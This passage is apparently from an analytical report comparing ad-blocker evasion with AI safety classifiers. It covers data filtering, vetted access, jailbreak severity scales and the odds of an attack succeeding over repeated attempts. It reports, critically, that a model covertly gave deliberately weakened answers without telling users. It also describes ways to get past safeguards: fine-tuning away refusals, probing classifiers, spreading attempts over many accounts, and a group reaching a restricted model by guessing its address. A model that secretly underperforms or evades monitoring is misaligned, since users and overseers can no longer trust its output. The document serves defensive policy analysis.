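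Some companies also let developers who build on their models loosen certain filters. Google lets developers using Gemini choose how strictly to filter harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, or turn those filters off entirely. Developers cannot turn off other protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material.

Such settings have legitimate uses. A company that moderates a forum has to show the model hateful posts, and a crime writer needs violent scenes. But the developer decides how much protection the users of its product get, and a developer with bad intentions can choose very little. The AI company has agreed to let developers loosen the filter this way, so doing it isn't evasion. The company can withdraw the option or close the developer's account, which gives it more control than it would have over a model that people have downloaded.

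Running an open-weight model is the most complete way to avoid a classifier. The developer can recommend a filter, and a business may well install one to protect its customers, but someone who wants harmful answers won't. A fairly small amount of further training is enough to undo the model's refusal training. After that, the developer can't repair the model, see how anyone uses it or take it back.

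People can run a large model without owning the hardware, because cloud companies rent out suitable machines by the hour. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold, but smaller models can run on home computers.

The Institute's trends report put the gap between the best open and closed models at roughly four to eight months. If that gap persists, a dangerous skill that first appears in a hosted model will be in a downloadable one four to eight months later, and a perfect classifier on the hosted model would delay general access to the skill only until then. The gap is an average across many abilities, though, and could be longer for the dangerous ones, especially if open-weight developers take care to leave them out.

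### Protection that stays in the weights

A developer can also filter a model's training data. A model that isn't trained on detailed material about biological weapons lacks that knowledge, so an attacker can't extract it. The filtering happens before the model's release, so people who download the model can't switch it off.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that makes open models, tested the idea in 2025 by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then ran a classifier on many of them. Anthropic's classifiers similarly have a first stage that uses little computing and a more careful second stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

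The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand and a large improvement on refusal training. An attacker would need to collect a lot of specialised text and know how to train a model on it, which a novice probably couldn't do.

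But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. An attacker with the right documents might need the model only to explain them. Larger models may also be better at inferring what their training data left out, and the experiment tested only models much smaller than the best ones.

Data filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out most detailed writing about growing a pathogen and still have a useful assistant. Hacking depends on a general understanding of software, so a model that didn't know enough to attack programs would probably be bad at writing and repairing them. And when a data filter removes something useful, the developer can't restore it for a particular scientist by changing a threshold, and would have to train the model again.

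### What the evader can see

Where a filter runs also affects how much the evader can learn about it. A publisher that tests an ad privately against EasyList can see which rule blocked it and change only the part that matched.

Browser makers can choose not to publish their lists, but a filter that runs on users' devices is hard to keep secret. The Trade Desk documented Safari's block by watching its own requests fail, and outsiders could read the public code of WebKit, the software Safari uses to load pages.

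A hosted classifier reveals much less to attackers. But an attacker can still learn from a blocked prompt, change it and try again, as Xin and colleagues' automated attacker did. Against a company's live system, each failed attempt costs money, takes time and may get the account closed. Attackers can avoid some of that risk by practising on a downloadable filter such as Llama Guard, but an attack that gets past one classifier may not get past another.

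Secrecy has limits as a defence. Security engineers generally want a system to stay secure even when attackers know how it works, because such knowledge tends to leak. Anthropic has published the general design of its classifiers but still relies on keeping the trained parameters private. If the parameters leaked, the company could retrain the classifier, but attackers could first test prompts against the leaked version offline, as publishers do with ads.

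### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

A company could reveal even less by not telling users when a safeguard has been applied. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5 for requests about building the most advanced AI systems, such as work on the infrastructure for training them. The model gave deliberately weakened answers without telling users. When a request concerned biology or cybersecurity, however, users saw a notice that a weaker model had answered. Anthropic disclosed the unannounced safeguard in Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

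*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers and policy experts began objecting to the policy within hours of the release on 9 June. One called it "secret sabotage". The critics included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. By the next day, the company had apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible.

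A hidden safeguard has an advantage over a visible one. An attacker who gets a refusal knows to try again, while one who gets a plausible but poor answer may believe the attack has worked. This would be most effective against novices, who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Experts could detect the safeguard by asking questions whose answers they already know or by comparing several models.

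But legitimate novices can't tell when the model has been weakened either. Goldman's sources objected that a tool should either do what they ask or openly refuse. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on AI engineering might also have published results without knowing that the model was weakened.

Hiding the safeguard would also have made its errors harder to fix. It would have affected about 0.03% of exchanges, or 300 in every million, and Anthropic would have had to find the mistakes with little help from the people affected. EasyList's wrongful blocks often went unreported for weeks, even though readers had a chance of noticing that part of a page was missing.

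When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. It didn't say that visibility would cause them. But if attackers can now tell when the classifier has caught them, Anthropic may need a wider safety margin to get the same protection, which would block legitimate users more often.

A company can withhold information from attackers without giving anyone a false answer. Some makers of online games ban cheaters in delayed batches so that the cheaters can't work out which action led to the ban. An AI company could similarly review suspicious conversations afterward and close accounts days later. The delay would make the company's detection harder to study, but the attacker would still have any harmful answer they had already received.

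## Do exceptions for trusted parties help or open new gaps?

The owner of a filter can also openly let selected parties through, to give them less reason to attack it. Adblock Plus has shown some ads on purpose since 2011, and AI companies now give approved customers models with fewer safeguards. But the filter stops checking wherever an exception applies, and other people may exploit that gap.

### Acceptable Ads

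eyeo started its Acceptable Ads programme in 2011. Adblock Plus subscribes new users to two lists by default: EasyList, and a whitelist of exceptions for ads that meet a published standard. Users therefore see these ads unless they opt out.

*The Acceptable Ads Standard*, from the Acceptable Ads Committee, requires ads to carry a label such as "advertisement". On a desktop page, ads may fill at most 15% of the area visible before scrolling. The standard bans pop-ups, autoplaying videos and nearly all animation.

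A publisher that wants an exception applies to eyeo, makes its ads comply with the criteria and signs a private agreement. eyeo then adds the exception rules and asks for comments on a public forum. Adblock Plus says it charges only companies that would gain more than 10 million extra ad impressions a month. Large publishers typically pay 30% of the revenue they would otherwise have lost, according to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019). The committee says that about 90% of participants pay nothing and that nobody can pay to avoid the criteria.

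eyeo counted 100 million users of the programme in 2018, and the 2026 report from eyeo counts more than 400 million. It says 96% have the exceptions switched on, although its own notes put the opt-out rate at 6%. Either figure probably owes more to the default setting than to enthusiasm for ads. uBlock Origin refused to join, as Gamba and colleagues recount, and has no such whitelist.

### Paying publishers to stop evading

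Defenders of the programme argue that it gives publishers a better deal than evading ad blockers. A large publisher that loses $100,000 to ad blockers could recover up to $70,000 after the fee, without hiring engineers or worrying about filter updates. A small publisher could keep all the revenue it recovers.

*Ad blocking forecasted to cost $54 billion in lost revenue for publishers* (eyeo, 2023) estimates that losses in 2024 could have reached $116 billion if publishers had no products for recovering lost revenue. eyeo sells such products, so its estimate should be read with some caution. Its 2026 report says that people who block ads spend 10 to 20% less time on pages that show them banners anyway, which would make evading ad blockers less profitable than it looks.

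None of these figures measures whether publishers that join the programme stop evading the filters. The largest companies may do better outside it. Facebook had enough engineers to get its ads past the filters, and so avoided sharing the revenue.

Critics object that eyeo sells exceptions to its own ad blocker, Adblock Plus. The better the blocker works, the more an exception is worth, and eyeo can earn money when its users see exempted ads. Some publishers called this extortion. German publishers sued, but a regional court in Hamburg ruled for eyeo.

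Users may not be getting the better ads they were promised. Roongta, Jose and colleagues (2025) found that people with Acceptable Ads saw 13.6% more problematic ads, such as those with deceptive health claims or fake countdown timers, than people with no blocker. According to NYU Tandon's *Ad blockers may be showing users more problematic ads, study finds* (2025), the study covered more than 1,200 ads in the United States and Germany. Ad exchanges that had recently joined the whitelist served fewer problematic ads, while those already on it served more of them to people with the blocker.

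An AI model labelled the ads, and its labels matched those of human experts only 79% of the time, so the result's exact percentage is doubtful. The result is still plausible because the standard mostly covers an ad's size, position and label, and a fraudulent ad can meet all of those requirements.

### From nine exceptions to almost six thousand

The most thorough study of the whitelist is *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements* (Walls, Kilmer and colleagues, 2015). It found that the whitelist had grown from nine rules in 2011 to 5,936 in April 2015. A single update in June 2013 added 1,262 rules for Google's search ads.

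The researchers visited the 5,000 most popular websites with a modified Adblock Plus, and at least one exception matched on 59% of them. A match didn't necessarily mean that the site showed whitelisted ads. The exception that matched most often let advertisers check whether an ad had led to a purchase. Another common one covered a Google server for fonts and scripts, which EasyList wasn't blocking anyway.

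About 89% of the exceptions applied only to named sites. The rest could apply on any site, and some were easy to abuse. One exempted every page element called `influads_block`, the name of one network's ad box, so any publisher could have exempted its own ads by giving them that name.

eyeo also gave exceptions to companies that manage parked domains, which are unused web addresses filled with ads. Any page signed with one of these companies' cryptographic keys could show ads, and at least 2.68 million domains did so. The keys were only 512 bits long, and Walls and colleagues cracked each one in about a week using eight desktop computers. Their test site then used a cracked key to get past every blocking rule. No real attacks were reported, so the weakness may never have been exploited.

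eyeo also made 61 sets of additions without announcing them on its forum. Several covered large companies such as Walmart, and one let nearly any site show Google search ads. The company confirmed that Google, Microsoft and Amazon paid for exceptions, but not how much, and it published no list of paying companies. Researchers could find the unannounced rules only because the whitelist itself was public.

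Enforcement also seemed lax. The criteria required whitelisted ads to be distinct from the page's content, but almost 90% of the people surveyed said that one type, a grid of pictures resembling links to articles, was not. The criteria have since become looser in at least one respect. In 2015 they kept ads out of the middle of a block of text, but they now allow ads up to 250 pixels high within an article.

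Walls and colleagues advised eyeo to disclose who pays, avoid rules that apply everywhere and set up a process for retiring old ones. They had found 35 duplicate rules and at least eight accidentally truncated ones.

### Two exceptions that publishers abused

Volunteers write EasyList's own exceptions mainly to undo mistaken blocks or to stop websites from detecting the blocker. Alrizah and colleagues describe two ways to abuse these exceptions and give a dated example of each.

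The editors made an exception for `shackvideo.com` in November 2010. The domain was deleted in May 2016, after which anyone could register it, and a website then used it to deliver ads. The editors noticed in January 2017 and removed the rule. They had presumably trusted the original site, but the rule contained only the domain name, so it also applied to the next site that used the name. Editors had to remove dead domains from their exceptions by hand, and they removed 353 over nine years.

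The other exception was too broad from the start:

`@@||redtube.com*/adframe.js`

EasyList sometimes lets files with names like `adframe.js` load, because sites use them as bait to detect ad blockers. One such rule contained an asterisk, which stands for any characters, so it also matched the unrelated domain `redtube.com.umamdmo.com` as long as `/adframe.js` appeared later in the address. The news site jpost.com served ads from an address of that form.

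Editors wrote the rule in January 2014 and discovered the abuse in November 2016. A single `^` after `redtube.com` would have prevented it, because in Adblock Plus syntax that character requires the domain name to end there, which excludes the longer name.

Alrizah and colleagues say many websites abused broad exceptions, but they don't give a total. They also don't say when jpost.com's abuse began, so it may have lasted almost three years or much less.

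### The same model with fewer safeguards

Vetted access to AI models resembles EasyList's exceptions more than Acceptable Ads. Through Acceptable Ads, eyeo can make deals with companies that would otherwise evade ad blockers, because a plainer ad still earns them money. An AI company has nothing similar to offer a criminal who wants ransomware. It can only make exceptions for legitimate users whose work the classifier blocks, such as penetration testers.

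Exceptions for trusted parties don't reduce criminals' incentive to attack the classifier, but they make a wide safety margin less disruptive. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests for exploits, 950 from professionals and 50 from criminals. If approved accounts let 800 of the professionals' requests through, the criminals' share of the remaining blocks rises from 5% to 25%. The company interrupts fewer people and has fewer innocent cases to sort through when it looks for attackers.

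Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, but only organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Google, access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. It added 150 more in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

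Security professionals can now apply through a permanent scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes in detail. It has three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of power grids or flight systems |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
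| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm must supply outside evidence, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without that evidence must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and document recent work for a client. Organisations in the upper two tiers must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use.

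Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. It may also turn down organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, or that could be forced to hand over their access. Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

OpenAI has an equivalent programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in it and calls Anthropic's programme similar. Anthropic's benchmark table compares Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber.

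### A guessed address

People got around the limits on Mythos Preview without a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group that met in a private Discord channel reached the model on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access, along with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, to guess the model's web address.

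According to Fortune (2026), the group had reportedly been using the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access more than two weeks into April. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

This resembles `shackvideo.com`, because in both cases people benefited from trust given to another party. A better classifier on the public models wouldn't have stopped the group, which went straight to the restricted model.

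### Expiry, scope and monitoring

EasyList's abused exceptions lasted because they had no end date and nobody regularly checked how publishers used them. Anthropic has partly addressed this in Defense Access, where the access keys that customers' software uses expire after seven days. From 15 December 2026, the company will stop accepting these keys in favour of safer methods.

A short-lived key limits the damage from theft, but the approval behind it can still become outdated. An approved company might be sold, or its certified testers might leave. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, but it first has to learn of such changes. Members of Project Glasswing move into the top tier without a new review for current models, which saves work but relies on old decisions. If approvals expired every year, it would be up to customers to prove that they still qualify.

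Anthropic has been stricter about scope. In its developer console, an administrator has to assign the access to a specific workspace other than the default one. If an organisation exceeds its number of approved users, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. Approval for internal work doesn't cover work for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

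Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default for monitoring. But some customers who were already exempt from data retention can stay exempt, which presumably makes misuse of their accounts harder to detect.

Identity checks help establish who is making a request, which a classifier can't determine from the text. Anthropic originally planned to block high-risk security work on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". But an identity check can't establish the purpose of a customer's later requests. In-house testing teams must confirm that somebody with authority approves each test in advance, and Anthropic mostly has to take their word for it. A dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen account would look like the approved customer. Anthropic therefore still needs classifiers for the activities it bans, and it warns that they may sometimes block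 permitted work too.

Outsiders can check these exceptions far less easily than they could check eyeo's. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secrecy is reasonable because a public list would tell attackers which companies to break into, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for overly broad approvals the way Walls and colleagues did. Like eyeo, Anthropic earns money from the customers it approves, though it has much more to lose from approving the wrong one.

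Small participants can join eyeo's programme free, while large ones pay. Anthropic's checks, by contrast, are hardest to pass for people without an established company behind them. An independent penetration tester can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing, so they still have as much reason as before to look for a way around the classifier.

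## How much leakage counts as defeat?

eyeo can let some ads through on purpose because an unwanted ad costs the reader only a moment's attention. A harmful answer from an AI system can cost far more, so a leak rate that would be excellent for an ad blocker may be unacceptable for a safety classifier.

Suppose an ad blocker and a classifier each miss 1% of what they should stop. Someone who would have seen 5,000 ads in a month sees 50, and probably thinks the blocker works very well. If 5,000 people ask an AI system how to make a nerve agent and 50 get usable instructions, hardly anyone would call the classifier a success, even if 49 of the 50 never act on the instructions. AI developers and government institutes now treat a major terrorist attack that uses AI as a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center.

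Much of the disagreement about AI classifiers comes from this difference in stakes. Pessimists and optimists both cite the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which experts broke every system but needed hours for the best-defended ones. Someone who fears that a single bypass could lead to mass deaths will see these results as defeat. Someone who worries more about ordinary crime may see them as success, because few criminals have the skill to do the same.

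### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The stakes also vary from one jailbreak to another. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how harmful the unlocked behaviour is and how much of it they unlock. The examples here come from computer security.

| Type | What it unlocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, or ambiguous ones | Finding a flaw that other tools can also find |
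| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Writing one kind of exploit |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviour | Writing exploits, ransomware and spyware with the same technique |

Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only one thing with them. That is reasonable if the attacker needs help with every step, but less reassuring if the attacker is an expert who needs help with only one step and the jailbreak happens to provide it.

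People also use "universal" in different ways. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, applies it to added text that works on many requests, possibly in unrelated fields such as hacking and biological weapons. FAR.AI's definition required success in only one field. Two reports of "no universal jailbreak" may therefore rule out different things.

The lack of agreed terms made the dispute over Fable 5 harder to settle. According to CNAS, Anthropic at first described Amazon's finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic was describing how much the jailbreak unlocked, while the administration was vouching for Amazon as a source.

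### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

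- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

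Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If somebody had used a jailbreak that month to get a model to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. If somebody used a jailbreak to get the model to do the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

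The scale therefore measures what a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing options. In the Log4Shell example, the rating's fall to zero is good news, since defenders can find the flaw too. But a rating could also fall without anyone being safer. If another company released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, breaking the first model would give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

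A rating can also rise when the technique hasn't changed. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once somebody posts it online.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a solid foundation but expects them to repeat the failings of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer matters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on those scores. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on where the model is used, and is far greater in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

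Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer that an independent body take over the work. It suggests the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security nonprofit OWASP. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the suggestion calls for some caution, but the companies' conflict of interest is real. In the Amazon case, a lower rating would have helped Anthropic get its model back on sale.

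CNAS wants the US government to assess jailbreaks itself, on four slightly different axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the content is) and diffusion (how many people can get the jailbreak). Depth has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It measures whether a jailbreak works for only a single question or keeps working through a long conversation, or while the model carries out a task by itself. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute developed a single-question jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer, agentic tasks within days.

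Anthropic still calls its scale a draft, but the idea seems to be spreading. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, has proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A shared scale would make it less likely that every company invents its own, but the industry would still be grading its own products.

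Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity, although a single leak could do more damage in biology. AI Frontiers describes a similar imbalance in how Anthropic handles jailbreak reports, with an open programme for cybersecurity and a restricted one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It attributes the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown rather than to the severity of the risks.

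### A thousand attempts or ten

A leak rate per attempt gives little idea of an attacker's chances unless one also knows how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the classifier, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company flags every failed attempt and closes the account after ten, the chance falls to about 1%, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

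The table also includes three rates from Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to break AI models. In its November 2026 challenge, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. Gray Swan's competition figures also include an average of 2.8%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
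| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Closing accounts helps a strong classifier much more than a weak one. At 11.4%, an attacker will probably succeed before the tenth flag.

The company also has to notice the attempts. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic uses for this. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation is harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classed as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations.

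Missing some attempts makes little difference. If the company noticed only 78% of them, an attacker would get about 13 attempts instead of ten before the tenth flag, and the chance of success would rise from about 1% to 1.3%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. At a rate of 1%, a legitimate user would collect ten flags in about 1,000 conversations, so someone who had 20 conversations a day would lose the account in under two months. The company therefore needs someone to review the flags before it closes an account, and the attacker can keep trying in the meantime.

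The 78% may also be too optimistic for the best jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues measured detection against another classifier's judgements, so a jailbreak that evaded both would not have counted as a miss. Still, they report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

### When one answer is not enough

Suppose a task needs 20 harmful answers and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting one. The attacker will need about 20,000 attempts on average. With ten attempts per account, that means about 2,000 accounts.

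A reusable jailbreak that works 80% of the time reduces this to about 25 attempts, five of which fail, so the attacker can usually finish on one account without reaching the tenth flag. Even if finding the jailbreak took 1,000 attempts, this approach would take about a twentieth as much effort as relying on luck, and the next person to use the jailbreak would need only about 25 attempts.

For this kind of task, the cost of a reliable jailbreak is a better measure than the leak rate. FAR.AI tried to estimate that cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Late detection is also more useful for this kind of task. If the company notices the attack after the fifth answer, it can cut the attacker off with most of the task unfinished, whereas an attacker who needed only one answer would already have it.

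### Shared methods and many accounts

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work, which isn't true of real attempts. An attacker with 100 accounts gets 1,000 attempts despite the ten-flag limit, which brings the chance of success back to 63%. About 70 accounts give a 50% chance. The limit therefore protects a system only if accounts are expensive to open or the company can tell that one person controls them all.

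Differences in skill can also make the average misleading. Suppose 99 of every 100 attackers would never succeed, however many times they tried, and the other succeeds on 10% of attempts. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but the skilled attacker has a 65% chance of getting through before the tenth flag, rather than the 1% that the average would suggest.

Gray Swan's competition figures suggest a similar but less extreme pattern. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, did, and they averaged 133 successes each.

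Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, so the figures don't prove that they lacked skill. But people who found a working method probably kept using it. Once such a method is public, unskilled attackers can use it too, so their chances all rise at once, and all fall when the company repairs the classifier.

### What publishers and misusers need

A publisher earns a fraction of a cent each time somebody sees an ad, so evading a blocker occasionally is almost worthless. Suppose a site's readers block one million ads a month, worth $3 per thousand. Showing all of those ads would earn the site $3,000, but showing 1% of them would earn $30, which wouldn't pay for an hour of a programmer's time. The publisher needs an evasion that works on most visits and keeps working.

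Publishers are also easy to identify, because the ad appears on a known website and has to lead the reader to a product for sale. EasyList's maintainers could therefore punish individual sites by blocking all their outside scripts, and regulators can act against firms that disguise their ads.

People who misuse AI are far fewer and hide among millions of ordinary users. Some need to succeed only once, and fixing the classifier the next day can't take back the answer they got. A publisher whose ads get past blockers only 1% of the time has a failed business, but a 1% success rate may be enough for someone who needs a single harmful answer.

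Many misusers, though, are more like publishers because they need repeated access. Zhang and colleagues mention an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to attempt intrusions into about 30 organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation. They add that criminal groups now run similar campaigns. Such campaigns take many requests, so a classifier that blocks most of them can make the operation slow and expensive even if some get through. Each extra request also gives the company another chance to notice. Blocking and detection are much less of a threat to an expert who lacks one piece of information.
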